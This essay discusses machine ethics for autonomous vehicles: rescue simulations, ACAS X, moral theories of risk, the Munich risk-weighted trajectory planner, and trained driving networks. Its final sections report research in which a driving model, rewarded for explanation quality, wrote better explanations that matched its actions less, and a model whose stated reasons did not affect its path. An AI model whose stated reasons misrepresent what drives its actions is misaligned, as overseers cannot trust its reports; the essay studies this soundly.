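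The utilitarian vehicle made a detour for anyone within five squares if this raised its score. The rule-bound vehicle tried to rescue only the assigned person and avoided the danger zones. One combined vehicle made detours but followed the rule about danger zones. Another also followed that rule, but made at most one detour, and only if it could still reach the assigned person in time. The table shows how often each vehicle rescued the assigned person when driving through a danger zone broke the rule but took no extra time.

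| Vehicle | Assigned person rescued |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 63.3% |
| Rule-bound | 81.1% |
| Combined | 50.7% |
| Combined, keeping its commitment | 81.1% |

A fifth vehicle, which ignored both the rule and the other people, rescued the assigned person every time. The rule-bound vehicle missed almost one assigned rescue in five because it obeyed the rule. In another version, each move into a danger zone took six units of time instead of one. The rule-bound vehicle then had a higher success rate than the one that ignored the rule, 81.3 per cent against 72.6, because driving around the danger was often quicker.

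Keeping the commitment also saved more people overall, which would matter even to a utilitarian who didn't mind missing the assigned person. The combined vehicle that kept its commitment saved 1.54 people on average in the first version, compared with 1.36 for the one that didn't. In the second version it saved more than any other vehicle, including the utilitarian one.

The utilitarian vehicle did poorly by its own standard because its forecast stopped too soon. It gained 50 points for picking someone up and lost 1 for each unit of time, so a detour of five squares seemed worth 45 points. It lost 100 points for a death, but it compared its present score only with its score at the moment of the pickup. If the assigned person's time ran out later, that death didn't count against the detour. A utilitarian who looked further ahead would often have rejected the detour.

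The difficulty of the computation doesn't excuse this. There were only 1,785 ways to choose which of the five people to collect, in what order, and when to unload. If the vehicle knew where everyone was and how long each journey took, it could compare them all in under two milliseconds, at a microsecond each. With 20 people to collect, there would be more than two quintillion orders even without counting the stops to unload, and the vehicle would need a method that didn't compare them all. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues didn't test how much time the vehicles needed to compute a decision. The 45 units ran down only as the vehicles moved.

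### An almanac for aircraft

The guardian robot made its forecasts while it moved, but some aircraft systems rely on calculations made in advance, like the almanac Mill's sailors took to sea. One example is ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory helped to develop. When another aircraft gets too close, the version for airliners advises pilots to climb, descend or avoid doing either. It is meant to replace TCAS, an older system whose designers wrote much of its logic by hand as rules.

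The engineers describe an encounter with a few numbers, such as the difference in height, how fast each aircraft is climbing or descending, how soon they will pass, and what advice the pilot already has. They estimate how the aircraft are likely to move and how quickly pilots respond. Then they assign penalties, by far the largest being for a near mid-air collision, which means passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Giving an alert carries a small penalty, and strengthening or reversing the advice adds more.

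These costs balance safety against unnecessary alerts. Without a cost for alerts, the system would tell pilots to climb or descend whenever there was the slightest risk. Pilots would then disturb other traffic and might learn to ignore the advice. The development team ran the system through large numbers of simulated encounters, consulted pilots, controllers and regulators about the results, and adjusted the costs where the system's behaviour was unsafe or unacceptable. The team could therefore reach a balance that people in aviation were willing to accept without having to derive the costs from a theory of what a life is worth.

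A computer turns the costs into a table by working backwards from the moment the aircraft pass. Suppose a collision costs 10,000 and an alert costs 10. If an alert 20 seconds before the aircraft pass leaves a 1 per cent chance of a collision, its average cost is 10 + 100 = 110. If waiting any longer would be worse, the table's entry for that moment is "alert", at a cost of 110.

Ten seconds earlier, an alert would leave only a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision, for a cost of 10 + 10 = 20. But there is an 85 per cent chance that the other aircraft will turn away by itself in the next ten seconds. Waiting therefore costs 0.15 × 110 = 16.5, and the entry is "wait". If the engineers raise the cost of a collision to 100,000, the early alert costs 110 and waiting costs 151.5, so the entry becomes "alert". The general formula is

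$$J_k(s) = \min_a \Big[ c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, J_{k-1}(s') \Big].$$

Here $J_k(s)$ is the lowest average cost from situation $s$ with $k$ steps to go, $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of action $a$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that $a$ leads to situation $s'$.

This method, called dynamic programming, avoids comparing every plan. Two sequences of manoeuvres that bring an aircraft to the same height and speed have the same possible futures, so the computer works out the best continuation only once. With a million situations, five actions and twenty steps, it has 100 million combinations to evaluate, which takes 100 seconds at a microsecond each. Evaluating every twenty-step plan at that speed would take three years. The computer does this work on the ground and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system estimates the current situation about once a second, looks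 up the nearest entries and selects the advice with the lowest penalty.

The moral problem is also easier than Harari's. Everyone on both aircraft wants to avoid a collision, so the system rarely has to protect one person by endangering another. It does weigh small disturbances on many flights against a few deaths, as a utilitarian would. Engineers could settle that trade-off at design time because it arises in every encounter.

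Pilots, unlike the stars in Mill's almanac, may not do what the table assumes. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, two crews received automatic instructions from the older system, one to climb and the other to descend. The crew instructed to climb instead followed a controller who had told them to descend, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed the automatic instructions.

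The table also has to stay small enough to compute and store. Five quantities with 40 possible values each give about 102 million situations. On a street, each pedestrian adds at least four more quantities, two for position and one each for speed and direction. A single pedestrian would multiply the number of situations by 2.56 million, to about 262 trillion. Engineers could keep a separate table for each pedestrian and combine the scores at run time, but they would have to decide how to do so when the manoeuvre that spares one pedestrian endangers another.

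## What do the theories say when harm is only probable?

ACAS X can treat a one per cent chance of a collision as a hundredth of a collision, because its designers were already adding up penalties for bad outcomes. But most moral philosophers described acts whose results the agent knows. Kant's borrower knows that he won't repay the money, and whoever diverts the trolley knows that one person will die. A car's computer has only estimates, such as a 6 per cent chance of injuring a cyclist.

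The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks probable harm is a problem for moral theory in general. *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) describes the difficulties it raises for utilitarian, duty-based, rights-based and contract theories. He calls the basic one the mixture appraisal problem. A theory may provide a judgement on killing a cyclist and on passing her safely, but not on a manoeuvre that could have either result. Philosophers have often left this step to decision theory, the study of rational choice, as if the rest were arithmetic once ethics had valued each outcome. Hansson disagrees because exposing someone to danger raises moral questions of its own, even when no harm results, as when a driver endangers children by racing past a school but hits nobody.

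Decision theorists also separate risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't, as *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* explains. The car's 6 per cent looks like a known probability, but it comes from a network whose training data may not have included a cyclist towing a trailer.

Utilitarianism is the easiest theory to extend to probable harm. Utilitarians can use the second guide on Holly Smith's list and choose the act with the highest expected value. But expected value ignores who bears the risk, so a 10 per cent risk to one person counts the same as a 1 per cent risk to each of ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* mentions that constraints, the moral significance of imposing a risk, and respect for other people's attitudes to risk are all hard to fit into a theory of this kind. For example, a passenger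 may accept some danger to arrive sooner, but she can't accept it on the cyclist's behalf.

### How likely must a death be before a rule forbids it?

Suppose a car must never kill an innocent person. If this rule forbids every action that might kill one, the car can't drive at all, but if it forbids only actions certain to kill one, it will almost never apply. The obvious compromise is a threshold, such as forbidding any action with more than a 5 per cent chance of killing an innocent person. Kant's universal-law test could be applied to a maxim that included this threshold, but it wouldn't determine how high the threshold should be.

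In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued that thresholds lead to contradictions. They imagined a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, and nobody is sure whether he is doing it on purpose. In their example, killing him is permissible if he is a murderer and absolutely forbidden if he is innocent. If the threshold is a 5 per cent chance of innocence, someone who puts the chance at 4 per cent may shoot.

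If a second skier on another slope threatens ten other people and also has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, each shot is permissible on its own. But if the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one skier is innocent is $1 - 0.96^2$, or 7.8 per cent, so shooting both is forbidden.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2019), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that constraints protect individual people. Each skier has a right not to be killed if he is innocent, and the doubt about each is small enough to permit killing him. The two skiers have no separate right as a pair, so no one can complain about the combined 7.8 per cent risk.

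This answers the case of the two skiers, but traffic often endangers the same person repeatedly. A child who crosses a road 200 times a year, with a 0.1 per cent chance of being hit each time, has an 18 per cent chance of being hit during the year. Someone who cares about the individual child has to decide whether the threshold applies to a crossing, a year or a childhood. An engineer could keep a dangerous manoeuvre below the threshold by treating it as ten short ones. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) discusses related problems under the names "partition sensitivity" and "threshold manipulation".

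A fixed threshold also ignores the benefits of taking a risk, and *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, calls it implausible to separate acceptable from unacceptable probabilities without considering them. A 4 per cent risk to a pedestrian might be acceptable if taking it saves a busload of children, but not if it only shortens the passenger's trip by half a minute. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, looks for principles that respect the rights of both the people exposed to a risk and those who impose it.

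Contract theorists could require consent to risk, but they can't require everyone's actual consent, because a single pedestrian could then veto all driving. Hansson proposes instead that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Delivery vans endanger cyclists, for example, but a cyclist may also depend on vans and ambulances. Hansson's test seems a sensible way to judge whether driverless cars should be on the road. People have time to apply it while designing the cars, but it doesn't settle which of two cyclists a car should endanger.

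### Three people and three trajectories

Suppose a car can't stop in time and has three trajectories left. Each gives three people, A, B and C, some chance of serious harm. A caused the danger by running into the road.

| Trajectory | Risk to A | Risk to B | Risk to C | Total | Total with A's risk halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 1% | 12 | 7 |
| 2 | 6% | 6% | 6% | 18 | 15 |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 11 | 11 |

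A car that minimises total risk takes trajectory 3 and places all the danger on C, who did nothing wrong. A car that minimises the greatest risk to any individual takes trajectory 2, although this raises the expected number of people harmed from 0.11 to 0.18. If A's risk counts for half because A caused the danger, the car takes trajectory 1. A rule against exposing anyone to more than a 5 per cent risk forbids all three trajectories.

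The ban therefore needs a second rule for cases in which every option breaks it. The other three rules are the obvious candidates, but they can lead to different decisions.

The philosopher Derek Leben would choose trajectory 2. *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) sets out his alternative to the utilitarian solution. The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each action. Like Rawls, Leben assumes that self-interested people who didn't know their own position would agree on maximin, so the car picks the action whose lowest probability of survival is highest. If serious harm here means death, the lowest probabilities for trajectories 1, 2 and 3 are 90, 94 and 89 per cent.

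Keeling (2018), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, rejects Leben's algorithm. He notes that its rule is leximin rather than maximin. Maximin compares only the worst-off people, while leximin breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off, then the third-worst-off, and so on. In a trolley case where one option leaves five people with a 1 per cent chance of survival and the other leaves one person with that chance, maximin ranks the options equally, but leximin favours sparing the five.

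Keeling also questions whether a probability of survival is a primary good, Rawls's term for things that people want whatever else they want, such as liberties and income. Survival surely is one, since nobody can carry out a plan without it. It is less clear that a probability of survival is, because a pedestrian who had a 94 per cent chance of surviving and wasn't touched is no worse off afterwards than one who was never in danger.

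Leximin can still require enormous sacrifices for a tiny gain. Suppose one action gives one person a 1 per cent chance of survival and nineteen others a 99 per cent chance. Another gives the first person a 2 per cent chance and the others 3 per cent. Leben's rule selects the second action, although it raises expected deaths from about 1 to about 19.

It isn't clear that self-interested people would agree to this. The economist John Harsanyi argued that someone who doesn't know her position should assume that she is equally likely to occupy any of them. In the example with A, B and C, her risk would be 4 per cent on trajectory 1, 6 per cent on trajectory 2 and 3.7 per cent on trajectory 3. She would choose trajectory 3, as a utilitarian would. Leben needs a reason for her to be more cautious. Rawls had reasons for caution when people choose the basic institutions of a society, where they have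 no basis for estimating their chances. Those reasons are harder to use when a car supplies a probability for each person.

### Goodall's case for managing risk

Leben and Keeling both start with crashes in which someone has to be endangered. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, argued in 2016 that the ethics of driverless cars shouldn't be limited to such cases. He thinks the trolley problem is useful for testing rules in extreme cases, but a real car has to act on estimates. It might estimate a 90 per cent chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement, a 70 per cent chance that she will run out, and a 98 per cent chance that the next lane is clear.

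Goodall proposes risk management, which multiplies the probability of each bad outcome by its severity. If the estimates in his example are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that the pedestrian is there and runs out, and a 2 per cent chance that something is in the next lane. The car should therefore change lanes unless a collision there would be more than 31 times as bad as hitting the pedestrian.

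This method always recommends something, whereas rules can conflict. It also avoids a fault that Goodall finds in ranked prohibitions. Suppose a car's first priority is to avoid pedestrians, its second is to avoid other vehicles, and its third is to avoid objects. If it were likely to collide with another vehicle, it might accelerate for a 1 per cent chance of escaping, even though braking would have led to only a mild bump. After a crash, investigators could also trace the method's calculation and adjust the numbers.

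Goodall's examples also show why the calculation needs ethics. A car driving between a lorry and a small car would lower the total risk by keeping further from the lorry. Over millions of miles, lorry drivers would have slightly fewer crashes, and drivers of small cars would have slightly more without having been consulted. By the same calculation, a car that had to hit one of two motorcyclists would hit the one wearing a helmet, because he is more likely to survive. Better estimates of the total risk won't answer objections to how it is distributed.

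### The Munich planner

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that tries to control both the amount of risk and its distribution. For each candidate trajectory, it calculates a risk to each road user,

$$R = p \times H,$$

where $p$ is the probability of a collision and $H$ is the estimated harm, from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts the most likely path of every other road user and how far they may stray from it. The planner uses this to estimate the probability of a collision at each moment and takes the highest risk at any moment as the risk of the whole trajectory.

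Harm depends largely on how much the collision changes a person's speed:

$$\Delta v_A = u \times \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}.$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the masses of the two road users, and $u$ is the speed at which they come together, which the planner calculates from their speeds and the angle of the collision. If a car of 1,600 kg hits a standing pedestrian of 80 kg at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. A second formula, fitted to American crash records, converts this change into the probability of a serious injury or worse. It has separate versions for people with and without a vehicle around them.

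The planner ignores age and sex. The researchers also declined to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, so they don't need a number for how much worse a death is than a broken leg, which a utilitarian engineer had to get from people. But their scale doesn't distinguish a fatal injury from a serious one that heals.

The planner first sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity, partly by whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk. The car must choose from the highest level available, so it exceeds the maximum only if every alternative does too. It then weighs risk against comfort and progress, unless no trajectory is valid, in which case it considers only risk. The 5 per cent ban lacked this kind of fallback.

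The cost of risk is a weighted sum:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R.$$

- $J_B$, which the researchers call the Bayes principle, is the average risk to all road users. Minimising it is the utilitarian part.
- $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- $J_M$ is based on the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The researchers trace this to Rawls, but Leben's rule compares probabilities of survival and theirs ignores probability.
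- $J_R$ is a discount for responsibility. It reduces the weight of people who break traffic rules and, slightly, of people in heavy vehicles.

The published equation prints $J_B$ again in the last place, but the text describes $J_R$.

The discount has the same weight as the average risk, to keep the car from endangering a responsible person without any benefit. The printed formulas don't achieve this, because they divide the average by the number of road users but leave the discount undivided. With three road users, each extra percentage point of risk to A adds a third of a point to the average and, if A is half responsible, half a point to the discount. The discount would then outweigh the added risk, so the formulas would favor endangering A. Dividing the discount by three as well would correct this.

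### Who chose the weights?

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp gave the principles equal weights in their first simulations and left society to decide the final values. Geisslinger (2024) then ran an online survey, reported in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*. Participants answered nine questions, each a choice between two distributions of risk. He excluded 26 of the 273 participants for answering at least one question in under two seconds. Among the rest, the average weights were 53 per cent for the Bayes principle, 12 per cent for equality and 35 per cent for maximin.

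Individual answers varied widely, and most participants were men aged 20 to 30. Geisslinger describes the average as a compromise rather than a consensus. For about 81 per cent of participants, some set of weights fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7 per cent expected from random answers. This suggests that most participants weighed something like these three principles, though not in the same proportions.

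The same planner can choose any of the three trajectories, depending on the weights and any discount for responsibility. In the example with A, B and C, if the worst possible harm is the same on every trajectory, the maximin term makes no difference. With equal weights of 1, the three trajectories have costs of 10, 6 and 11, so the car takes trajectory 2. With the survey weights, the costs are 2.84, 3.18 and 2.82, so it takes trajectory 3. If A is half responsible and the corrected discount applies, the costs become 1.96, 2.65 and 2.82, so it takes trajectory 1.

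Adding the principles together also changes what they mean. Rawls gave the worst-off person priority, but in a weighted sum, a large enough reduction in average risk outweighs that person's claim. In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, a published reply to the Munich paper, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) cite Beauchamp and Childress, who ask doctors to balance several moral principles. They also cite those writers' critics, Gert, Culver and Clouser, who object that doctors can't tell from a list of principles what to do when the principles conflict. The same objection applies here. The Munich planner resolves such conflicts with its weights, but the only justification for those weights is a survey.

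### What happened in 2,000 simulated scenes

Geisslinger ran the planner in 2,000 scenes from CommonRoad, a public collection of urban, rural and motorway traffic situations. Some scenes came from recorded traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. He compared the planner with an ordinary one, which was the same software without the risk terms, and with a selfish one that minimised only the risk to its own car. He also tested the three main principles separately. The table gives the total harm from all simulated crashes, with harm to each person scored from 0 to 1. "Everyone else" includes pedestrians, cyclists and other unprotected people.

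| Planner | Own car | Everyone else | Unprotected people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Combined, with survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

Most of the improvement came from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner cut total harm by 46 per cent and more than halved the harm to other people, because avoiding a crash protects the people the car would have hit as well as the car itself.

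The combined planner caused only 2 per cent less total harm than the selfish one, but it distributed the harm differently. Harm to unprotected people fell by 1.91, while harm to people in the planner's own car rose by 0.51 and harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07. Geisslinger describes this as a shift from unprotected people to the planner's own car, but people in other vehicles bore about two-thirds of the increase. In the earlier test with equal weights, people outside the car faced lower risks than with the selfish planner but suffered about the same harm in crashes.

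A plain utilitarian planner would have done almost as well for unprotected people. Adding equality and maximin to the Bayes principle reduced harm to this group by 0.08 but raised total harm by 0.31. There were so few crashes that differences this small could be due to chance. Maximin alone did barely better than ignoring risk, probably because it disregards probability and so gives a remote danger the same weight as an imminent one.

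Other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so Geisslinger couldn't test the responsibility principle, the one most likely to change how people behave. The scenes were also much harder than ordinary driving. In a 2023 competition on CommonRoad, the winning programs solved 36 to 50 per cent of them.

Lowering the maximum acceptable risk reduced harm only up to a point. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making* (2023) found that lower limits can reduce risk across the same number of scenes. In Geisslinger's tests, a limit of one in 100,000 reduced the combined planner's total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but with a limit of one in a million, harm rose to 12.73. He suggests that a cautious car that slowed or stopped could be hit by traffic that couldn't react to it.

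Jackson and Smith's problem arises again here because the limit applies separately to each two-second plan. A 20-minute journey contains 600 stretches of two seconds. If the risk to a passenger were just under one in 100,000 in each stretch, the total could reach about 0.6 per cent, or one serious injury in 170 journeys. A passenger would presumably want a limit on the risk of the whole journey.

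### The price in milliseconds

Geisslinger timed a prototype written in Python on one core of a laptop processor. Ordinary planning took about 1.1 milliseconds per candidate trajectory. Assessing risk added 1.3 milliseconds and assessing responsibility added 0.3, which together increased the planning time by 145 per cent. In a typical scene with five other road users, predicting their movements took 85 milliseconds, and working out where they could legally go took 22.

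With 100 candidates, this comes to about 377 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 5 metres. The planner is supposed to produce a new trajectory every 100 milliseconds, and in the prototype the predictions alone take nearly that long. If Geisslinger is right to expect that a faster programming language and parallel processing will solve this, the delay is an engineering problem.

Applying the moral principles took only about 0.1 per cent of the added computation, and most of the rest went on estimating collisions and harm. Once people have set the weights, a computer can combine utilitarian, egalitarian and Rawlsian terms in microseconds. Engineers can test different weights before release, because the planner's public code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, runs all 2,000 scenes in about 48 hours on ten parallel threads with a graphics processor.

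The researchers' university, TUM (2023), announced plans to test the software on the road in its research vehicle, EDGAR. Geisslinger's dissertation still described these tests as future work.

Later papers change different parts of the design. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) still assigns a risk to each road user but predicts their movements with another network, which should improve the estimates that every principle depends on. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) instead evaluates trajectories by how well they fit people's reasons. It draws on philosophical work about keeping automated systems responsive to human reasons.

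## Can moral judgement be trained into a machine instead of derived from a theory?

The Munich planner's weights came from an online survey, which did not show that they were the right ones. Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a formula at all. In their view, a good person sees what a situation calls for, and nobody could write down everything she responds to. Engineers who accept this might train a machine on examples of good judgement, much as they already train machines to recognise cyclists.

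### Judgement without a rulebook

John McDowell argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that a kind person is reliably sensitive to what kindness requires, and that this sensitivity is more like perception than deduction. He thought that if she tried to reduce her outlook to rules, she would sooner or later meet a case where applying them mechanically seemed wrong to her, even though her outlook hadn't changed.

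McDowell argues that judgement without a rule need not be arbitrary. He uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to keep adding 2. After 1,000 the pupil writes 1,004 and 1,008, and he insists that he is going on as before. The teacher can give him a second rule to explain the first, but he may misapply that one too. Even arithmetic, which nobody calls arbitrary, relies on people sharing a sense of what counts as going on in the same way.

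McDowell also denied that a virtuous person always weighs her reasons. He thought that when she sees she has to help someone, her reasons for doing something else stop counting. A good driver who sees a child in the road doesn't weigh the seconds she will lose by braking against the child's safety, as a machine minimizing a cost function would. A constraint on the machine's actions comes closer to how she decides, but somebody has to specify in advance when it applies.

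Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of moral particularism, holds that a fact can favour an act in one case and count for nothing, or even against it, in another. Someone who has borrowed a book from a friend normally has a reason to return it to him, but Dancy thinks she has no reason to do so if she discovers that he stole it from a library. Similarly, when a pedestrian looks straight at an approaching car, the driver usually has a reason to drive on, because she has seen the car, but her look is a reason to stop if she is trying to warn the driver about someone lying round the bend.

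A defender of rules can add exceptions for stolen books and warnings, but Dancy sees no reason to expect the list to end. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000) that people learn words like "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. They argued that this would be impossible unless right acts had some pattern in common.

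Training a network depends on such a pattern existing. Once trained, the network is a fixed formula with a great many numbers, so anyone who thinks no formula of any length could capture good judgement should doubt the network too. McDowell's argument is easier to reconcile with training if he is objecting only to rules that a person could state and apply mechanically, because a network might pick up a pattern too complicated to state.

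### Testing what nobody can state

If nobody can state the pattern a machine has learned, nobody can inspect it either, which is a serious drawback in a machine that can kill people. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield could check their robot's written rule in all 65,536 of its cases, but engineers can only sample the behaviour of a network that drives from camera images. They would have to test the network on about 30,000 representative emergencies, without a single wrong choice, to be 95 per cent confident that it chooses wrongly in fewer than one in 10,000. They would have to repeat the test each time they retrained the network.

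Somebody also has to mark the 30,000 answers. If McDowell is right, no marking scheme will be enough, and the engineers will need markers who already have good judgement. They will then have to decide what to do when the markers disagree.

A particularist can point out that states license human drivers after a short test, without asking for a written account of their moral outlook. But a driver has had years of correction from other people, and her misjudgements affect only the roads she drives on, while a network's misjudgement is repeated in every car in the fleet. The objection therefore seems right about a network that makes the final decision. It is weaker against a trained network whose proposals must satisfy explicit constraints, such as those Waymo describes.

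### Habit without reasons

A neural network acquires its responses roughly as Aristotle thought people acquire character, through repeated practice and correction. Once trained, it responds without deliberating, like the soldier in Aristotle's example who is surprised by danger. Such a network performs about the same number of operations for every scene, so a hard moral case takes it about as long as an easy one.

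Aristotle required more than this of virtue. In the second book of the *Ethics* he says that a virtuous agent must know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake and act from a firm and unchanging character. A network whose weights are fixed arguably meets the last condition. But it doesn't choose acts for their own sake, since it would have learned to accelerate towards children just as readily if its training had rewarded that.

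Aristotle thought that acting virtuously requires the right motives but that practising a craft well does not. A well-made shoe is good whatever the shoemaker's motive, and a pedestrian might reasonably regard safe driving as a craft. Motives may matter more in war, where some critics of autonomous weapons object that a machine can't kill for the right reasons.

A lack of understanding can also make a machine drive worse. Aristotle compares good natural tendencies without understanding to a strong body that moves without sight and falls heavily. In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), the philosopher Julia Annas distinguishes skill from routine. Driving the same way to work becomes a routine, done the same way each time, whereas a skilled pianist keeps adapting and can explain to a learner why she plays a passage as she does. A network may have learned only the routine. Engineers have tried to supply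 the missing understanding by training networks on people's moral judgements and by having them put reasons into words.

### Two raters and 200 collisions

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, tried the first approach at Stony Brook University. They wrote 200 scenarios in which braking can't prevent a collision, and kept 40 for testing. A small network receives 40 numbers describing a scenario, such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians are in each direction, and selects one of three actions: stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. One pass through the network takes about 44,000 multiplications, which a processor doing a billion a second would finish in under 50 microseconds.

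The moral judgements came from two people at a college who had never studied ethical theory. They saw pairs of manoeuvres and picked the more ethical one. A second network learned to give each manoeuvre a score $R$ that would predict their choices by the formula

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}.$$

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that a rater will prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. The driving network then trained for two million steps. The learned score made up 70 per cent of its reward, and fixed safety terms made up the rest.

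Mbrice and colleagues compared the network's choices with a utilitarian label, the manoeuvre that hits the fewest pedestrians. The network matched the label in 17 of the 40 test cases (42.5 per cent). When they dropped the human feedback and rewarded the network directly, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 90.3 per cent is the highest point on a training curve, not a result on the test cases. With only 40 test cases, the true rate behind the 42.5 per cent could also lie anywhere between about 29 and 58 per cent.

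They conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most people, and that the network learned this preference faithfully. Their evidence is also consistent with the network having learned poorly from the raters. Swerving left was the utilitarian answer in 100 of the 200 scenarios, so a program that always swerved left would have matched half the labels, but the network trained on human feedback never chose it. A preference for self-sacrifice or inaction doesn't obviously explain why the network would swerve right but never left, unless the scenarios treated the two sides differently. In describing how the learned score drifted away from the true one, Mbrice and colleagues say that it had overfitted to noise in the raters' preferences.

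Even if the network did learn the raters' preference, two raters can't show what people in general prefer. If the public were evenly split on self-sacrifice, two people picked at random would still agree half the time. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that their finding is about these two raters.

They also trained a network on a "Kantian" label, which was "maintain course" in every scenario. A network that ignored its input could get this right every time, so they used the condition only to check that the training software worked. The condition would not test Kant's ethics even if they required a car to stay in its lane, which is doubtful.

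In the direct training, the network's inputs already include the count of pedestrians in each direction, so the utilitarian label follows from comparing three numbers. A few lines of code would match that label every time, while the trained network peaked at 90.3 per cent. When people can state the rule they want, training a network to imitate it adds errors. The reason to train a network is to capture judgements that nobody can state as a rule, and for those the experiment had only the two raters.

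### Cars that put reasons into words

A driver with Annas's kind of skill can explain what she is doing. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that writes a short explanation before it plans a path, for example that it is slowing down because a pedestrian is crossing. A second component uses the camera images and the explanation to plan the next 6.4 seconds. It starts with a random series of steering and acceleration commands and refines it into a path in ten rounds.

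In NVIDIA's tests, the model performed better when it wrote explanations. On difficult scenes, the best of six attempts by a small version was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 0.99 metres for one trained only on paths. In 75 hard simulated scenes, the model left the road in 11 per cent with explanations and 17 per cent without. Near-collisions fell from 4 to 3 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error.

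NVIDIA reports a delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests, and a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in that time. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, timed the version that NVIDIA released to the public and got about 4 seconds for one path, in which the same car would travel 56 metres. They used a powerful desktop computer, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the difference shows how much the delay depends on the equipment and set-up. The explanations were only 11 to 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), but the desktop produced about ten tokens a second, so the words alone took between one and two seconds. A computer would have to produce tokens more than ten times as fast to write even the shortest explanation in 99 milliseconds.

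Jeon and colleagues point out that a slow model can still be useful alongside a faster one that does the immediate driving, which is how Waymo uses them. Engineers can also train a model with explanations and then build a faster one that leaves them out. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that the faster model may keep the improvement in driving but lose the link between reasons and actions.

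### Do the stated reasons govern the car?

Even when a model writes an explanation, the link between that explanation and its decision can be weak. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves the driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose. Suppose a car changes lanes and the model's explanation is a fallen tree. If that explanation reflects how the model chose, the car should stay in its lane when someone removes the tree from the image.

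NVIDIA found that training can make a model's explanations diverge from its path. It trained a small version of its model further with different rewards. Another AI model graded the explanations from 0 to 5, and simple rules checked whether each explanation matched the path.

| Rewarded for | Quality of explanation | Agreement with path | Distance from human path | Near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
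| (before this training) | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Explanation | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Explanation and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Explanation, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only good explanations, the model wrote better ones but followed them less, so anyone judging its character by its words would have wrongly thought it had improved. Rewarding agreement between the explanation and the path corrected this, but agreement doesn't show that the explanation influenced the path, because the model can choose the same path without it. Foutter and colleagues compared 200 pairs of outputs from two Alpamayo models, one of which had received extra training by reward. The extra training often improved the path when the explanation was no better, and sometimes when it was worse.

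Researchers can directly test whether a driving model's explanation influences its planned path by replacing the explanation and measuring how the path changes. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in a driving simulator. The model ORION had the closest match between its words and its actions, but the meaning of its words did not affect the path. Inserting one of its own explanations for braking shortened the path by 0.44 metres on average, and the same words in random order shortened it by 0.43. Replacing the whole explanation with the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it by 0.85. ORION's words and actions apparently matched because both were based on the same images.

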